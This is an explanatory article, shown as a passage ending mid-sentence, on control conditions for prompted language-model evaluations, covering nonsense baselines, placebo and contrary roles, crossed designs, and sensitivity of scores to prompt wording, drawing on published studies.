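# Control checks for prompted language-model evaluations: nonsense baselines and human comparison groups

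## What a control check is and why prompted evaluations need one

A control check is an extra condition in a test of a language model. The evaluator removes the supposed cause of a result, runs the test again, and checks whether the result remains. Placebo groups in drug trials serve the same purpose. With language models, the evaluator may remove the meaning of a sentence, the role the model had to play, or the question that goes with a set of answers.

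A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Evaluators usually measure a model with a benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. The score is most often accuracy, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items.

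A benchmark score is usually meant to measure something broader than performance on the benchmark's particular items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a more abstract phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Control checks are one way to test construct validity, which is the degree to which the score is evidence about the phenomenon.

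The prompt is the text the model receives, which contains the item and usually an instruction. Many systems also have a separate system prompt for standing instructions that come before the user's first message. A role-setting prompt tells the model who to be and can appear in either place. In a prompted evaluation, the evaluator gives the model the task in a prompt without first training it on that task, so the score depends on both the model and the prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, counts prompt formatting as part of the evaluation protocol, along with the choice of items and the scoring of outputs.

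### An invented example: the literary critic

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can judge how meaningful a sentence is. The prompt begins "You are a literary critic" and asks for a rating from 1 (no meaning) to 7 (a great deal). The evaluator gives the model good aphorisms, such as "A borrowed coat never keeps out the whole winter", and it rates them highly. These ratings alone don't show that the model recognizes meaning.

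The example is made up, but real studies use similar set-ups. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026), people rated how much a sentence made sense on a scale from 1 to 7, and *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) had models rate pseudo-profound sentences on a five-point scale under several prompts.

At least four explanations fit the critic's high ratings equally well, and each calls for a different control.

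| What might produce the high ratings | Control condition | Result that would favour this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the sentence | Put nonsense in place of the aphorisms; keep the role and the instruction | Ratings drop sharply |
| The role: critics in the training text tend to find meaning in things | Keep the aphorisms; remove the role or replace it with an irrelevant one | Ratings of the same aphorisms drop |
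| A habit of giving high numbers | Submit flat sentences and strings of unrelated words | Ratings stay high whatever goes in |
| Poetic style | Write nonsense in the style of an aphorism, and put the aphorism's thought in flat prose | The stylish nonsense gets high ratings and the flat version does not |

Style is a surface cue here, a feature of the item that can be used to predict the answer without the skill being tested. In other tests, the cue may be the length of an answer option or its word choice.

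The reasoning behind the table is simple. A high score supports a claim about a skill only if the score falls when the evaluator removes what the skill works on. A skill at recognizing meaning works on meaning. If the ratings survive its removal, something else was enough to produce them, and the high ratings for real aphorisms are no evidence of the skill. (The model may still have the skill. This test just hasn't detected it.)

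A fall in the ratings is more encouraging, but the control may have removed more than one thing. Scrambling the words of an aphorism destroys its grammar and rhythm as well as its meaning. If ratings collapse on scrambled text, the evaluator can rule out a habit of giving high scores to everything, but has learned very little about whether style affects the ratings. The last row of the table therefore specifies nonsense that keeps the style. The four explanations can also be true together, each contributing a point or so to the rating, in which case the evaluator needs to measure how much each contributes.

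### Why a score above chance is not enough

Many benchmarks already include a limited comparison, the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing (25% with four options, 20% with five). On the critic's scale, random ratings would average 4. An average well above 4 would show that the ratings are not random, but it would not distinguish between the four explanations, since all of them predict it.

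Multiple-choice tests have the same problem in a less obvious form. HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, presents the start of a short passage and four possible endings. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) ran it with the full items, with the start of the passage deleted, and with "Lorem ipsum" filler text in its place. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, scored 79.2% on the full items, which is 54 points above chance and suggests considerable common sense. The same model scored 64.6% with no passage to complete and 52.3% with the filler.

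About 40 of the 54 points remain when the model has nothing to reason about. The difference between the real and control conditions, called the contrast, is under 15 points if the control is an empty space and about 27 if it is filler. Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for this test, and the right one depends partly on what the evaluator puts in the gap.

The endings explain much of this. HellaSwag took its correct endings from existing text and generated the wrong ones with the first GPT model, from 2018, which wrote far worse than current systems do. Chizhov and colleagues had a newer model annotate the whole validation set and checked a sample of its labels against human annotators. They found utterly implausible wording among the wrong endings in 85.1% of items, so a model can often answer by picking the least broken sentence.

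Chizhov and colleagues found that, on average, 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same without the passage. Many of these unchanged predictions were wrong, so another possible explanation, that the models had seen the answers in training, would not account for them. The researchers concede that they cannot rule this out for models whose training data is secret.

Gemma 3 12B scored 58.9% on Winogrande, a benchmark with two options per item and therefore a chance level of 50%. Without the question text, it scored 49.8%. The small margin above chance depended entirely on the question, unlike the much larger margin on HellaSwag.

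### How much wording alone can change

In a prompted evaluation, the instruction may produce misleading results, as may the test items discussed so far. The evidence for this is fairly dramatic, though there is some dispute about how to interpret it.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, chose a task that leaves little room for argument about the right answer. They put 100 short factual or explanatory requests to up to thirteen models and required a reply of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A script counted the words. Each model answered three times under each wording, and nothing changed between conditions except the sentence that stated the length. There was no system prompt. For the nine models in one comparison, the share of replies with the correct length was:

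| Wording of the requirement | Correct length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 33.8% |

The two middle rows are control checks, which test whether negative phrasing explains the lower scores. In an earlier round with eleven models, the "avoid" wording had scored 20.5 points below the plain one. Zhan and colleagues therefore wrote two positive versions, one longer and one that put the number later in the sentence. The second lost 18.2 points even though it contained no negation. Without those two rows, the results would have seemed to show that models struggle with negation.

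The wording "Use no word count except N" also changed the rankings, reversing 24.1% of the model pairs that had a clear order and moving Claude Opus 4.8 from first to fifth of eleven. An evaluator cannot correct for this with a general rule about which phrasings work best, because the "avoid" wording did best when the requirement was a strict data format (JSON) instead of a word count.

Five human annotators judged whether the wordings differed in meaning. All five read the plain instruction and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" as the same requirement, yet the models' success rate was 12.2 points lower on the second. The panel was small, but the instruction is not subtle.

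Some of the sensitivity to prompt format that researchers have reported is probably not real. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, note that switching answer options from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models on a science benchmark, ARC-Challenge. They then examined the usual scoring method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option and doesn't use a written answer. Under that method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% over twelve prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged whether written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

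This is a serious objection to a lot of older work on prompt formatting. It may also apply to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), in which Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues reworded nearly 53,000 benchmark questions five ways each. They found that the scores of 34 models declined while their ranking stayed fairly stable. They took each model's single most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) as its answer, so some of the decline could come from the scoring. The objection applies less to the word-count results, because a script counts words the same way however the model phrases its reply. The script does count any heading or preamble as part of the answer, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a different counting rule could change the absolute rates.

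There is less evidence on tasks without a right answer, like the critic's. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of how novel a model's outputs are, compares one prompt with five rewordings. Mistral Large 4's average score rose from 5.16 under the original prompt to 7.97 under one of the rewordings. Its scores changed more than any other model's, and some of the change may be noise because there were ten responses per rewording.

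Deleting "You are a literary critic" removes the role, but it also shortens the prompt and changes what comes first, so the deletion doesn't isolate the role's effect. In the word-count experiment, a longer sentence with the same meaning was enough to lower the score by 6.7 points. To isolate the role's effect, an evaluator needs a placebo role of similar length and form that has no bearing on literature.

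### What benchmark authors usually check

Bean and colleagues give the best available picture of ordinary practice. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then recorded what each paper measured, how, and with what justification.

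Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, even counting those that merely suggested that their design captured what users want. A human baseline appeared in 32.4%, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

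The last two figures matter most for control checks. Without a human result, readers have little basis for judging whether a model's score of, say, 10% is high, which is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends human baselines. A contrast is a difference between two noisy numbers, so if five papers in six do not report the noise, their readers cannot tell a real contrast from sampling error.

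These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer recoded 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Practice may have improved since, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, still describes consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

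One of the review's eight recommendations is to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark item usually demands several abilities at once. For instance, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult, and a model that gets the format wrong loses the point even if it could do the task. They recommend testing the side ability separately and establishing a baseline for it. For GSM8K, where a wrong answer may come from poor reading, logic or arithmetic, they suggest having the model answer with a mathematical expression and letting the scoring program calculate the result.

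## Writing nonsense sentences that can serve as a baseline

A nonsense baseline is the score a model gives when an evaluator replaces the meaningful input with input that has no usable meaning. For the literary critic, it would be the average score for sentences that nobody can make sense of. Such sentences are surprisingly hard to write, and readers find meaning in much of what researchers have published as nonsense.

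### Four kinds of nonsense

The table shows four kinds of nonsense made from the critic's aphorism, "A borrowed coat never keeps out the whole winter", ordered roughly by how much of the original each one destroys.

| Kind of nonsense | What it removes | What it leaves | Rival explanation it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words that don't fit together: "A toasted verb never rents out the whole elbow" | The thought and the topic | Grammar, length, familiar words, the tone of an aphorism | Style produces the ratings |
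| Invented words in real grammar: "A splenned gope never thabs out the whole vortle" | The thought, the topic and the meaning of every content word | Grammar, word endings, length, some of the tone | The sentence pattern alone produces the ratings |
| Shuffled words: "Whole never the coat out winter a keeps borrowed" | Grammar, rhythm and most of the thought | Topic, vocabulary, length, a little of the tone | Particular words, such as "winter", produce the ratings |
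| Random strings: "Q xvtkrpwz gjbn lqzdf wmkxc hrv tzp bqjnd kfwxgl" | All of the above | Length and spacing | The model gives high numbers to anything |

The order is rough because invented words remove a sentence's topic but keep its grammar, while shuffling breaks the grammar. A shuffled sentence still contains "borrowed", "coat" and "winter", so a reader can identify the topic and, with patience, even rebuild the sentence.

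Suppose the critic gives the real aphorism a 6, the random letters a 1 and the toasted verb a 5. Style then accounts for most of the rating, and an evaluator who had tried only random letters would have missed this. A model may also object to random letters instead of giving a number, which needs its own scoring rule. Nonsense made of real words in real grammar comes closest to removing only the meaning, but it is also the easiest kind for a reader to interpret.

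### Matching the nonsense to the real items

If the nonsense items are longer than the real ones, or use rarer words, either difference could cause a drop in the ratings. To limit this, the evaluator starts from a real item, keeps the small grammatical words ("a", "never", "the") and swaps each content word for one with the same part of speech, the same ending and roughly the same length and frequency. Keeping the frame "A … never … the whole …" preserves much of the style. Replacing "borrowed" with "toasted" is an imperfect match, because "toasted" is rarer. The evaluator can avoid this problem by taking forty aphorisms and randomly redistributing their nouns, verbs and adjectives among them, so that every word occurs equally often in both conditions.

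*Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) studied whether models attach a meaning to a sentence pattern itself by filling templates with random real words of the right part of speech, which produced sentences like "She traded her the epicenter". The experiment it adapted had used invented words such as "norp", but the researchers worried that a model might behave erratically on tokens it had not seen in training. This is less of a concern for current models, which split unfamiliar words into familiar pieces. However, this splitting means that a sentence of invented words may contain more tokens than the original, even when the word count is the same.

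*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes a scriptable way to put invented words into ordinary sentences. The words come from the ARC Nonword Database, a list of 358,534 one-syllable strings that look like English words but mean nothing. Hand-written rules add endings to these strings, and the script then substitutes them for real words wherever the part of speech matches.

### How much published nonsense is nonsense

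In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó checked whether the deviant sentences in existing datasets are meaningless. They distinguish anomalous sentences, which are odd but make sense in some situation, from pure nonsense, which makes sense in none. "The building bounced through the party" is anomalous, because it could describe a guest dressed as a building. Their example of pure nonsense is "settling dog transparent".

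They drew 40 sentences at random from each of five datasets:

| Dataset | What is wrong with its sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ADEPT | An added adjective makes the statement impossible | "Dead ice is melted." |
| BLiMP | A lifeless thing takes a role that needs a living one | "Every pie knows Eva." |
| PAP | Subject, verb and object don't go together | "The humor requires the merger." |
| CConS | The relative sizes of two objects are wrong | "A plane entered a car." |
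| Cusp | A metaphor has garbled wording | "The date was a bus." |

For each sentence, two small open models, Microsoft's Phi 4 Mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each wrote a short context in which it might make sense. Crowd workers, sixteen in all, rated each sentence on its own, from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense), then read one of its contexts and rated it again. Each sentence received four pairs of ratings, two for each model's context.

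Without a context, ratings averaged about 3.9, near the middle of the 1-to-7 scale, and were spread almost evenly across it. Phi's contexts raised the average to 5.33 and Llama's to 5.38. The rating for "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from 1 to 6 with either model's context. In Llama's, lightning flashes made the painted objects seem to run. Neither model wrote a context that worked for "The posterity conducts the origin".

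Olsen and Padó report that 45.5% of the sentences were purely nonsensical on their own and 24.5% in context. Both figures are probably too high. Raters gave the lowest score, 1, only 56 times in context, too few for 49 sentences (24.5% of 200) to have received it twice each, so the percentages seem to include every sentence that at least one rater scored 1. Requiring two such ratings would limit the share in context to at most 14%.

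The most common rating was 1 for BLiMP, as one would expect of nonsense, but 7 for ADEPT. Both raters gave the highest rating to 36% of the ADEPT sentences, including "An entangled mammal plays".

Some of this evidence is weak. Writers can make nearly any sentence meaningful if they may invent a world for it. Many of the contexts were fantasies, and in some the writer made up a usage, for example by claiming that "Small bush wins no more" is a poker saying. The ratings without context are better evidence, but the workers alternated between bare sentences and sentences in context, and may have started to imagine contexts for the bare ones. The raters also agreed poorly with each other, with a Kendall's tau of 0.164 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones).

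The two models also rated the sentences and gave much lower scores than people did. Llama's most common score for a bare sentence was 1 and Phi's was 2. Adding a context raised Llama's scores in almost the same pattern as the human ones, while Phi gave a 7 in context 18 times as often as Llama did. These results are a reason not to replace paid human raters with a model when screening nonsense sentences, because both models gave very low scores to sentences that people understood and for which the models themselves could write a convincing context.

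### Sentences that only look like nonsense to their writers

In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) compared 211 students with six models on 240 short sentences. (The paper reports 235 recruits and 14 exclusions, which would leave 221 students, not 211.) Half of the sentences were "sensible" examples of conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic or Gen Z slang language. The other half were "non-sensible" counterparts, which lacked whatever made the original an idiom, a joke and so on. Students and models rated the sentences from 1 to 10 on forty questions, such as "Is this sarcastic?"

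The non-sensible counterpart of "I adopted a dog today" is "The dog adopted me today", which pet owners say to mean that the animal chose them. This sentence is anomalous at most by Olsen and Padó's standard, and many other items are not even anomalous. "Parallel lines will never meet" is a fact of school geometry, "I love your shirt" is a compliment, and "I got an F in Economics 101" is bad news. At least a dozen of the twenty non-sensible sarcastic items are things people say every day. A few of the 120 items come closer to being non-sensible, such as "I made morning this coffee" and "There are 32 classes in the kids".

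The plain sentences are decent controls for testing whether a joke affects the answers, but they can't show how a model responds to meaningless input. "I used to be a baker, and had to knead dough" keeps the topic and nearly all the words of a pun, so lower scores on "Do you find this funny?" would show that the joke itself mattered. Bollepally and colleagues found that models matched the students less well on the non-sensible half, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.75 for the average ratings, but so many of those items make sense that the result is little evidence about nonsense.

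They acknowledge that the set rests on their own intuitions and would benefit from wider human validation. They already have the data for this, because "Is this meaningful?" is one of the forty questions. With about 32 sentences per student, each sentence must have received around 28 answers. Sorting the sentences by those answers would show which could serve as a nonsense baseline.

### Rating the items before use

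An evaluator can avoid these problems by having people rate the nonsense first. The raters should see the nonsense mixed with real sentences, in random order and without any contexts, and rate how much sense each one makes. Olsen and Padó also asked how easy it was to think of a suitable context, but left those answers out of the analysis because they correlated so closely with the ratings of sense. An open question, "What could this sentence mean?", is probably more useful. Someone might read the sentence about the toasted verb as saying that an overused word buys little elbow room. If several raters find a reading like this, the evaluator has to drop the sentence, even if it looked absurd to its writer.

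Two raters per sentence are not enough when agreement is as low as 0.164. Ten or twenty would be safer. There is no standard cut-off, but one workable rule is to keep a sentence only if its average rating is 2 or lower on the seven-point scale and at most one rater has offered an interpretation. The evaluator should fix the rule before seeing the model's responses, to avoid dropping sentences because they spoil the result.

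Most candidate sentences will probably fail. More than half of the sentences in Olsen and Padó's sample seem not to have received a single rating of 1 without context, even though they came from datasets that other researchers had built to contain deviant sentences. An evaluator might need to write 150 or 200 sentences to get 50 usable ones. Some will pass only because the raters happened to be strict or tired, so it is worth having a second group rate the sentences that pass.

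### Invented words as neutral content

Invented words are also useful in tests where the input should still pose a solvable problem. The validity of a logical argument depends only on its form, so the evaluator can replace the nouns with invented ones without changing the right answer. What the model has learned about the original nouns can then no longer help or mislead it.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues used this method in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) to study content effects, the tendency to reason better when the right answer agrees with what one already believes. They wrote new problems, so that models could not have seen them in training, and made several versions of each. In the simplest task, the believable version is "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are…", and the right answer is "smaller than seas". The belief-violating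 version has the premise that seas are smaller than puddles, and the nonsense version uses the invented words "vuffs" and "feps".

The second task was to judge whether a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, is valid. The researchers wrote twelve sets of four arguments. The four arguments in a set were about the same three things (reptiles, animals and flowers, for example) and combined valid and invalid forms with believable and unbelievable conclusions. The nonsense arguments had the same forms but used invented nouns.

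The third was the Wason selection task, in which the solver sees four cards and a rule, such as "if they are drinking alcohol, then they must be 21 or older", and must pick the two cards that could show a violation, in this case "beer" and "16". Picking two cards at random is correct one time in six.

The tests covered five models, all now old: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. In 2023, a group of 625 people in the UK answered one question from each task. A follow-up with another 360 people offered a bonus for a correct Wason answer but left out the nonsense version. Participants also rated how believable the statements were, and they rated the ones meant to be believable higher than the rest.

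On the simple comparisons, people and models did well in every version, and content made no significant difference. On the syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when the logically correct answer agreed with prior beliefs. People and models leaned slightly towards calling nonsense arguments valid, so these arguments did not provide the neutral midpoint they were meant to. GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla leaned heavily that way, whatever the form of the argument. Removing the content therefore still left a default answer. A model that calls every argument valid scores 50% on a balanced set, the same as guessing, so an evaluator will notice this default only by reporting results for valid and invalid arguments separately.

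Using invented words in the Wason task changed the problem. An ordinary arbitrary rule might concern plural words, and the solver has to recognize that a card reading "shoes" shows one. Nobody can do this with a meaningless word, so Lampinen and colleagues wrote rules like "If the cards have less gluff, then they have more caft", with cards that state directly whether they have more or less gluff. Some models did better on the nonsense rules than on the arbitrary ones, and the PaLM 2 models sometimes did about as well as on realistic rules. The researchers note that the new format may make the inferences more direct, although in a separate check the models handled the basic matching about equally well in all versions. People did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance only on the realistic rules.

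The effect of content varies much more among newer models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested fourteen on syllogisms, including a nonsense version with "blargs" and "zimons". Twelve were more accurate when logic agreed with intuition than when it didn't. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and reached 46.9 points among the weaker ones. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work that found content effects beyond syllogisms, across various rules of propositional logic. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) removes the content more thoroughly by translating each statement into a logical formula and having a theorem-proving program decide whether the argument is valid. The content can't affect the prover's decision, though it might still affect the translation.

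### Models can recover meaning from invented words

All of this assumes that invented words carry no meaning. The assumption is reasonable for a short, isolated sentence, but Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, show that it can fail badly for longer texts. They replaced most of the content words in a passage with pronounceable strings chosen not to resemble English words, but kept the word order, the grammatical words and endings like "-ing" and "-ed". They then asked a model to translate the result.

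One passage came from an ESPN sports article published the same day, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have seen it in training. The model worked out that "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" meant 88 receptions for 884 yards, and that a team was offering a player a one-year deal for $12 million. The numbers and the dollar sign had not been replaced, which must have helped. The model recovered the subject and most of the facts, but it named the wrong teams and missed the writer's opinion, turning the player's years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth".

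A single real word can help a model recover the meaning of a text written with invented words. Someone on Reddit asked whether a kind of Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated a version with invented words as a question about MSG, the flavour enhancer, in the United States. When the researchers put "Netherlands" back, its translation became a question about Dutch smoked beef and closely matched the original.

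They also replaced every content word in a passage about American law with the word "BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro still wrote a paragraph explaining that federal law overrides state law. It changed the example from hearing-aid labels to cigarette warnings, which suggests that it was reconstructing the text and not recalling it. But it correctly named Massachusetts, which is hard to infer from blanks. The passage comes from the materials of a published study, so the output may partly reflect memory of the passage, or knowledge of a real dispute over Massachusetts tobacco rules.

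These are selected examples. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also plot how similar the translations of 150 longer passages were to the originals, but the full results are still to come. They say people seem to do worse but give no human scores for comparison. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) adds support by testing models on tasks that resemble constructed languages. Some outputs matched the answer key exactly or almost exactly, and the paper argues that the content of the instruction explains this better than word statistics do. The two papers describe the ability differently, but it creates the same problem for evaluators. If the model can work out what the invented words stand for, a high rating for the "nonsense" may be a rating of the original meaning.

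Keeping the text short is the main way to prevent a model from recovering the meaning of nonsense sentences. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas concede that nobody can confidently interpret "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" on its own, but a model that saw it inside a paragraph of similar text translated it as "He dragged a spare chair", one word away from the original. An evaluator should therefore present invented-word sentences one at a time, without numbers or real names, and ask the model in a separate session to translate each one. Any sentence whose translation comes close to the original is unsuitable.

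Famous sayings are risky, even short ones, because models may recognize them from the grammatical words alone. Models recognized the opening of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" after the researchers had blanked out nearly everything except words like "and", "the" and "did". The sentence about the borrowed coat is safer because it isn't a known proverb.

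## Separating the effect of a role from the effect of the task

Once an evaluator has sentences that human raters agree are nonsense, the obvious next step is to give them to the literary critic. This alone won't explain the critic's ratings, because they may depend on the role as well as the sentences. To separate the two, the evaluator needs a crossed design, which combines every role with every kind of input. Four roles and two kinds of input make eight cells:

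| Role | With real aphorisms | With nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: "You are a literary critic" | The high ratings that need explaining | If ratings stay high, the critic's praise doesn't depend on meaning |
| None | If ratings are just as high, the role isn't the cause | Shows how generous the model is by default |
| Placebo: "You are a marine biologist" | If ratings match the critic's, any role would have done | Shows whether any role at all makes the model kinder to nonsense |
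| Contrary: "You are a complete novice at literature" | If ratings match the critic's, expertise in literature isn't the cause | Shows whether the model plays a novice as confused or as easily impressed |

A role can shift all the ratings equally, or it can change how well the model tells aphorisms from nonsense. Suppose that without a role the model gives aphorisms an average of 4.5 and nonsense an average of 3, and that the critic role raises the aphorism average to 6. If the nonsense average rises to 4.5, the role has added 1.5 points to both. If the nonsense average falls to 2, the gap has grown from 1.5 points to 4, so the role has improved the model's discrimination. (Statisticians call such a change in the gap an interaction.) The aphorisms average 6 in both cases, so an evaluator who looks only at them can't tell which has happened.

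Running the nonsense under the critic role alone doesn't show what effect the role has. Ratings of 6 and 4.5 would show that the critic distinguishes the two kinds of sentence a little. But if the model gives the same ratings without a role, the role has no effect. If it gives 4.5 and 3, the role raises both ratings by 1.5. If it gives 4.5 for both, the role accounts for the whole difference between them.

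Running the nonsense statements only without a role is worse. The evaluator would then compare the model's rating of 6 for aphorisms in the critic role with its rating of 3 for nonsense without a role, and report a difference of three points. If the role raises every rating by 1.5 points, half of that difference comes from the role rather than the meaning of the text.

Ratings near the ends of the scale can also mislead. If the aphorisms already average 6.8 out of 7 without a role, a role that makes the model more generous has almost no room to raise their ratings but can still raise those of the nonsense. The gap between the two shrinks, and the critic appears to have worse judgment than the default model. Including some mediocre aphorisms helps because their ratings have room to rise.

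### A prompt that changes how often the answer is yes

An expert prompt can greatly change a model's answers without improving them. In *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak*, Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter (2024) tested whether models can find the points in a conversation where a listener could speak. They played recordings of unscripted talk to 118 undergraduates, who said "hmm" or "yes" wherever they felt a response was possible. A gap between two words counted as an opening if more than 30% responded there.

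Seven models then read the same conversations word by word and decided after each word whether there was an opening. One prompt was a version of the students' instructions. The other, the "expert" prompt, added theoretical background on how people take turns in conversation. The results for three of the models were:

| Model | Prompt | Openings the model found | "Yes" answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
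| Mistral 7B | Participant | 80.4% | 3.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Expert | 26.6% | 3.7% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | Participant | 92.3% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | Expert | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4 Omni | Participant | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 Omni | Expert | 18.5% | 12.2% |

Mistral was about equally bad under both prompts. Its F1 scores, which combine the two percentages in the table, were 0.064 and 0.065. An evaluator who had tested only real openings would have wrongly concluded that the expert prompt made Mistral much worse. Judging from the paper's agreement figures, only about 3% of the gaps were openings, so random "yes" answers would also have been correct about 3% of the time. By the same arithmetic, Mistral answered "yes" at more than three-quarters of the gaps under the participant prompt and at less than a quarter under the expert prompt.

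GPT-4 Omni was the best of the seven models, though still poor, and the expert prompt made it answer yes more often, not less. So evaluators can't assume that an expert prompt makes every model stricter, and they can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the role, because the expert prompt contained a good deal of theory. Umair and colleagues would have needed a third prompt with equally long background on an unrelated subject to separate the two.

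### Expert roles on questions with right answers

The most useful evidence on placebo roles comes from Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*. They first reviewed 21 papers that had used roles, which they call personas, to improve performance, and found that some had no condition without a role. They then proposed three requirements for how a role should affect a model:

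| Requirement | What should happen | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise advantage | An expert in the task's subject does at least as well as no role | Score with the role minus score without it |
| Robustness | Irrelevant details, such as a name, change nothing | The same difference, for the worst-scoring irrelevant role in a group |
| Fidelity | More education or closer expertise gives better scores | Kendall's tau between the expected and the observed order of the roles |

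The experiment tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some expert roles were fixed for the whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology". For others, Gemma 2 27B, one of the nine models tested, wrote a broad, a focused and a niche role for each question (history, ancient history and Minoan civilization, for example). The irrelevant roles gave the model one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours.

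Expert roles met the first requirement in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, but a role with no significant effect also meets it. Llama 3.1 70B never did significantly worse with the question-specific experts, but even with the focused ones it did significantly better in only 37% of tasks. Niche experts lowered Gemma 2 27B's scores in 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved. Across all the models, expert roles helped or had no effect in history, but hurt or had no effect in physics and engineering.

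Irrelevant roles, such as "Your favorite color is green", had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of tasks, even though such details should have no bearing on a task like algebra. The effect was usually harmful, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points.

The 30 points are not a typical effect, because the robustness measure takes the worst result among the twelve names or six colours. The worst of twelve noisy results will usually look bad even if names have no effect. A standard significance test that ignored this selection could find a drop in up to about a quarter of tasks by chance. The highest rates are far above that, and a regression over all models and tasks also found significant drops for names and colours, so at least part of the effect is probably real. To estimate the usual effect of a placebo role, an evaluator should still average the results of several roles rather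 than take the worst.

In 3% to 14% of tasks, depending on the model, every irrelevant role in a group did better than no role. If the researchers had compared only an expert role with no role on those tasks, they could easily have credited expertise with a gain that a first name also produces.

Larger models were not significantly more robust. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also told the models that irrelevant attributes should not influence their answers. This helped the largest models, those with 70 billion parameters or more, but smaller ones tended to do worse. All nine models date from 2024. Newer ones may be more robust, but an evaluator has to test that for each model. The study used only meaningful questions with right answers, so it doesn't show how roles affect ratings of nonsense.

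### When the role produces the measured result

Roles have more influence when there is no right answer to constrain the model. *Who Is ChatGPT?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PsychoBench, a set of thirteen psychological questionnaires for language models. To check whether the questionnaires were valid for models, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo five roles: its default as a helpful assistant, an ordinary person, a hero, a psychopath and a liar. In each role, the model filled in the questionnaires and answered TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions.

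The model's questionnaire scores changed with the role it played. When it played an ordinary person, it scored close to human averages. When it played a psychopath or a liar, it scored higher on a scale of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA hardly changed between roles, except that it did badly when playing a liar.

Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the questionnaires are valid, because a model told to be a psychopath both scores like one and produces more toxic answers. This is reasonable evidence that the questionnaires can detect a character, but much weaker evidence that the default scores describe the model itself, since a few words in the prompt can change them. The default condition also included a role, as its system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant". PsychoBench therefore compared five roles with one another, without a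 role-free condition.

A model that answers wrongly when told to lie is following its instructions, so its wrong answers are not evidence that it has lost the knowledge. Similarly, low ratings from a contrary role such as "novice" show that the model can act like a novice, but not that the critic's ratings come from expertise.

A more recent example has a much larger effect. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used models to simulate the users of products and services. In one of its twelve case studies, GPT-5.6 Sol played 800 medical professionals, 200 in each of four groups, who all reviewed the same fictional patient record. An AI assistant had declared the patient eligible for a clinical trial, although a genetic test was still pending and one of the patient's drugs broke the trial's rules. Each simulated reviewer chose whether to prioritize the genetic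 evidence, the drug conflict or a complete check of eligibility.

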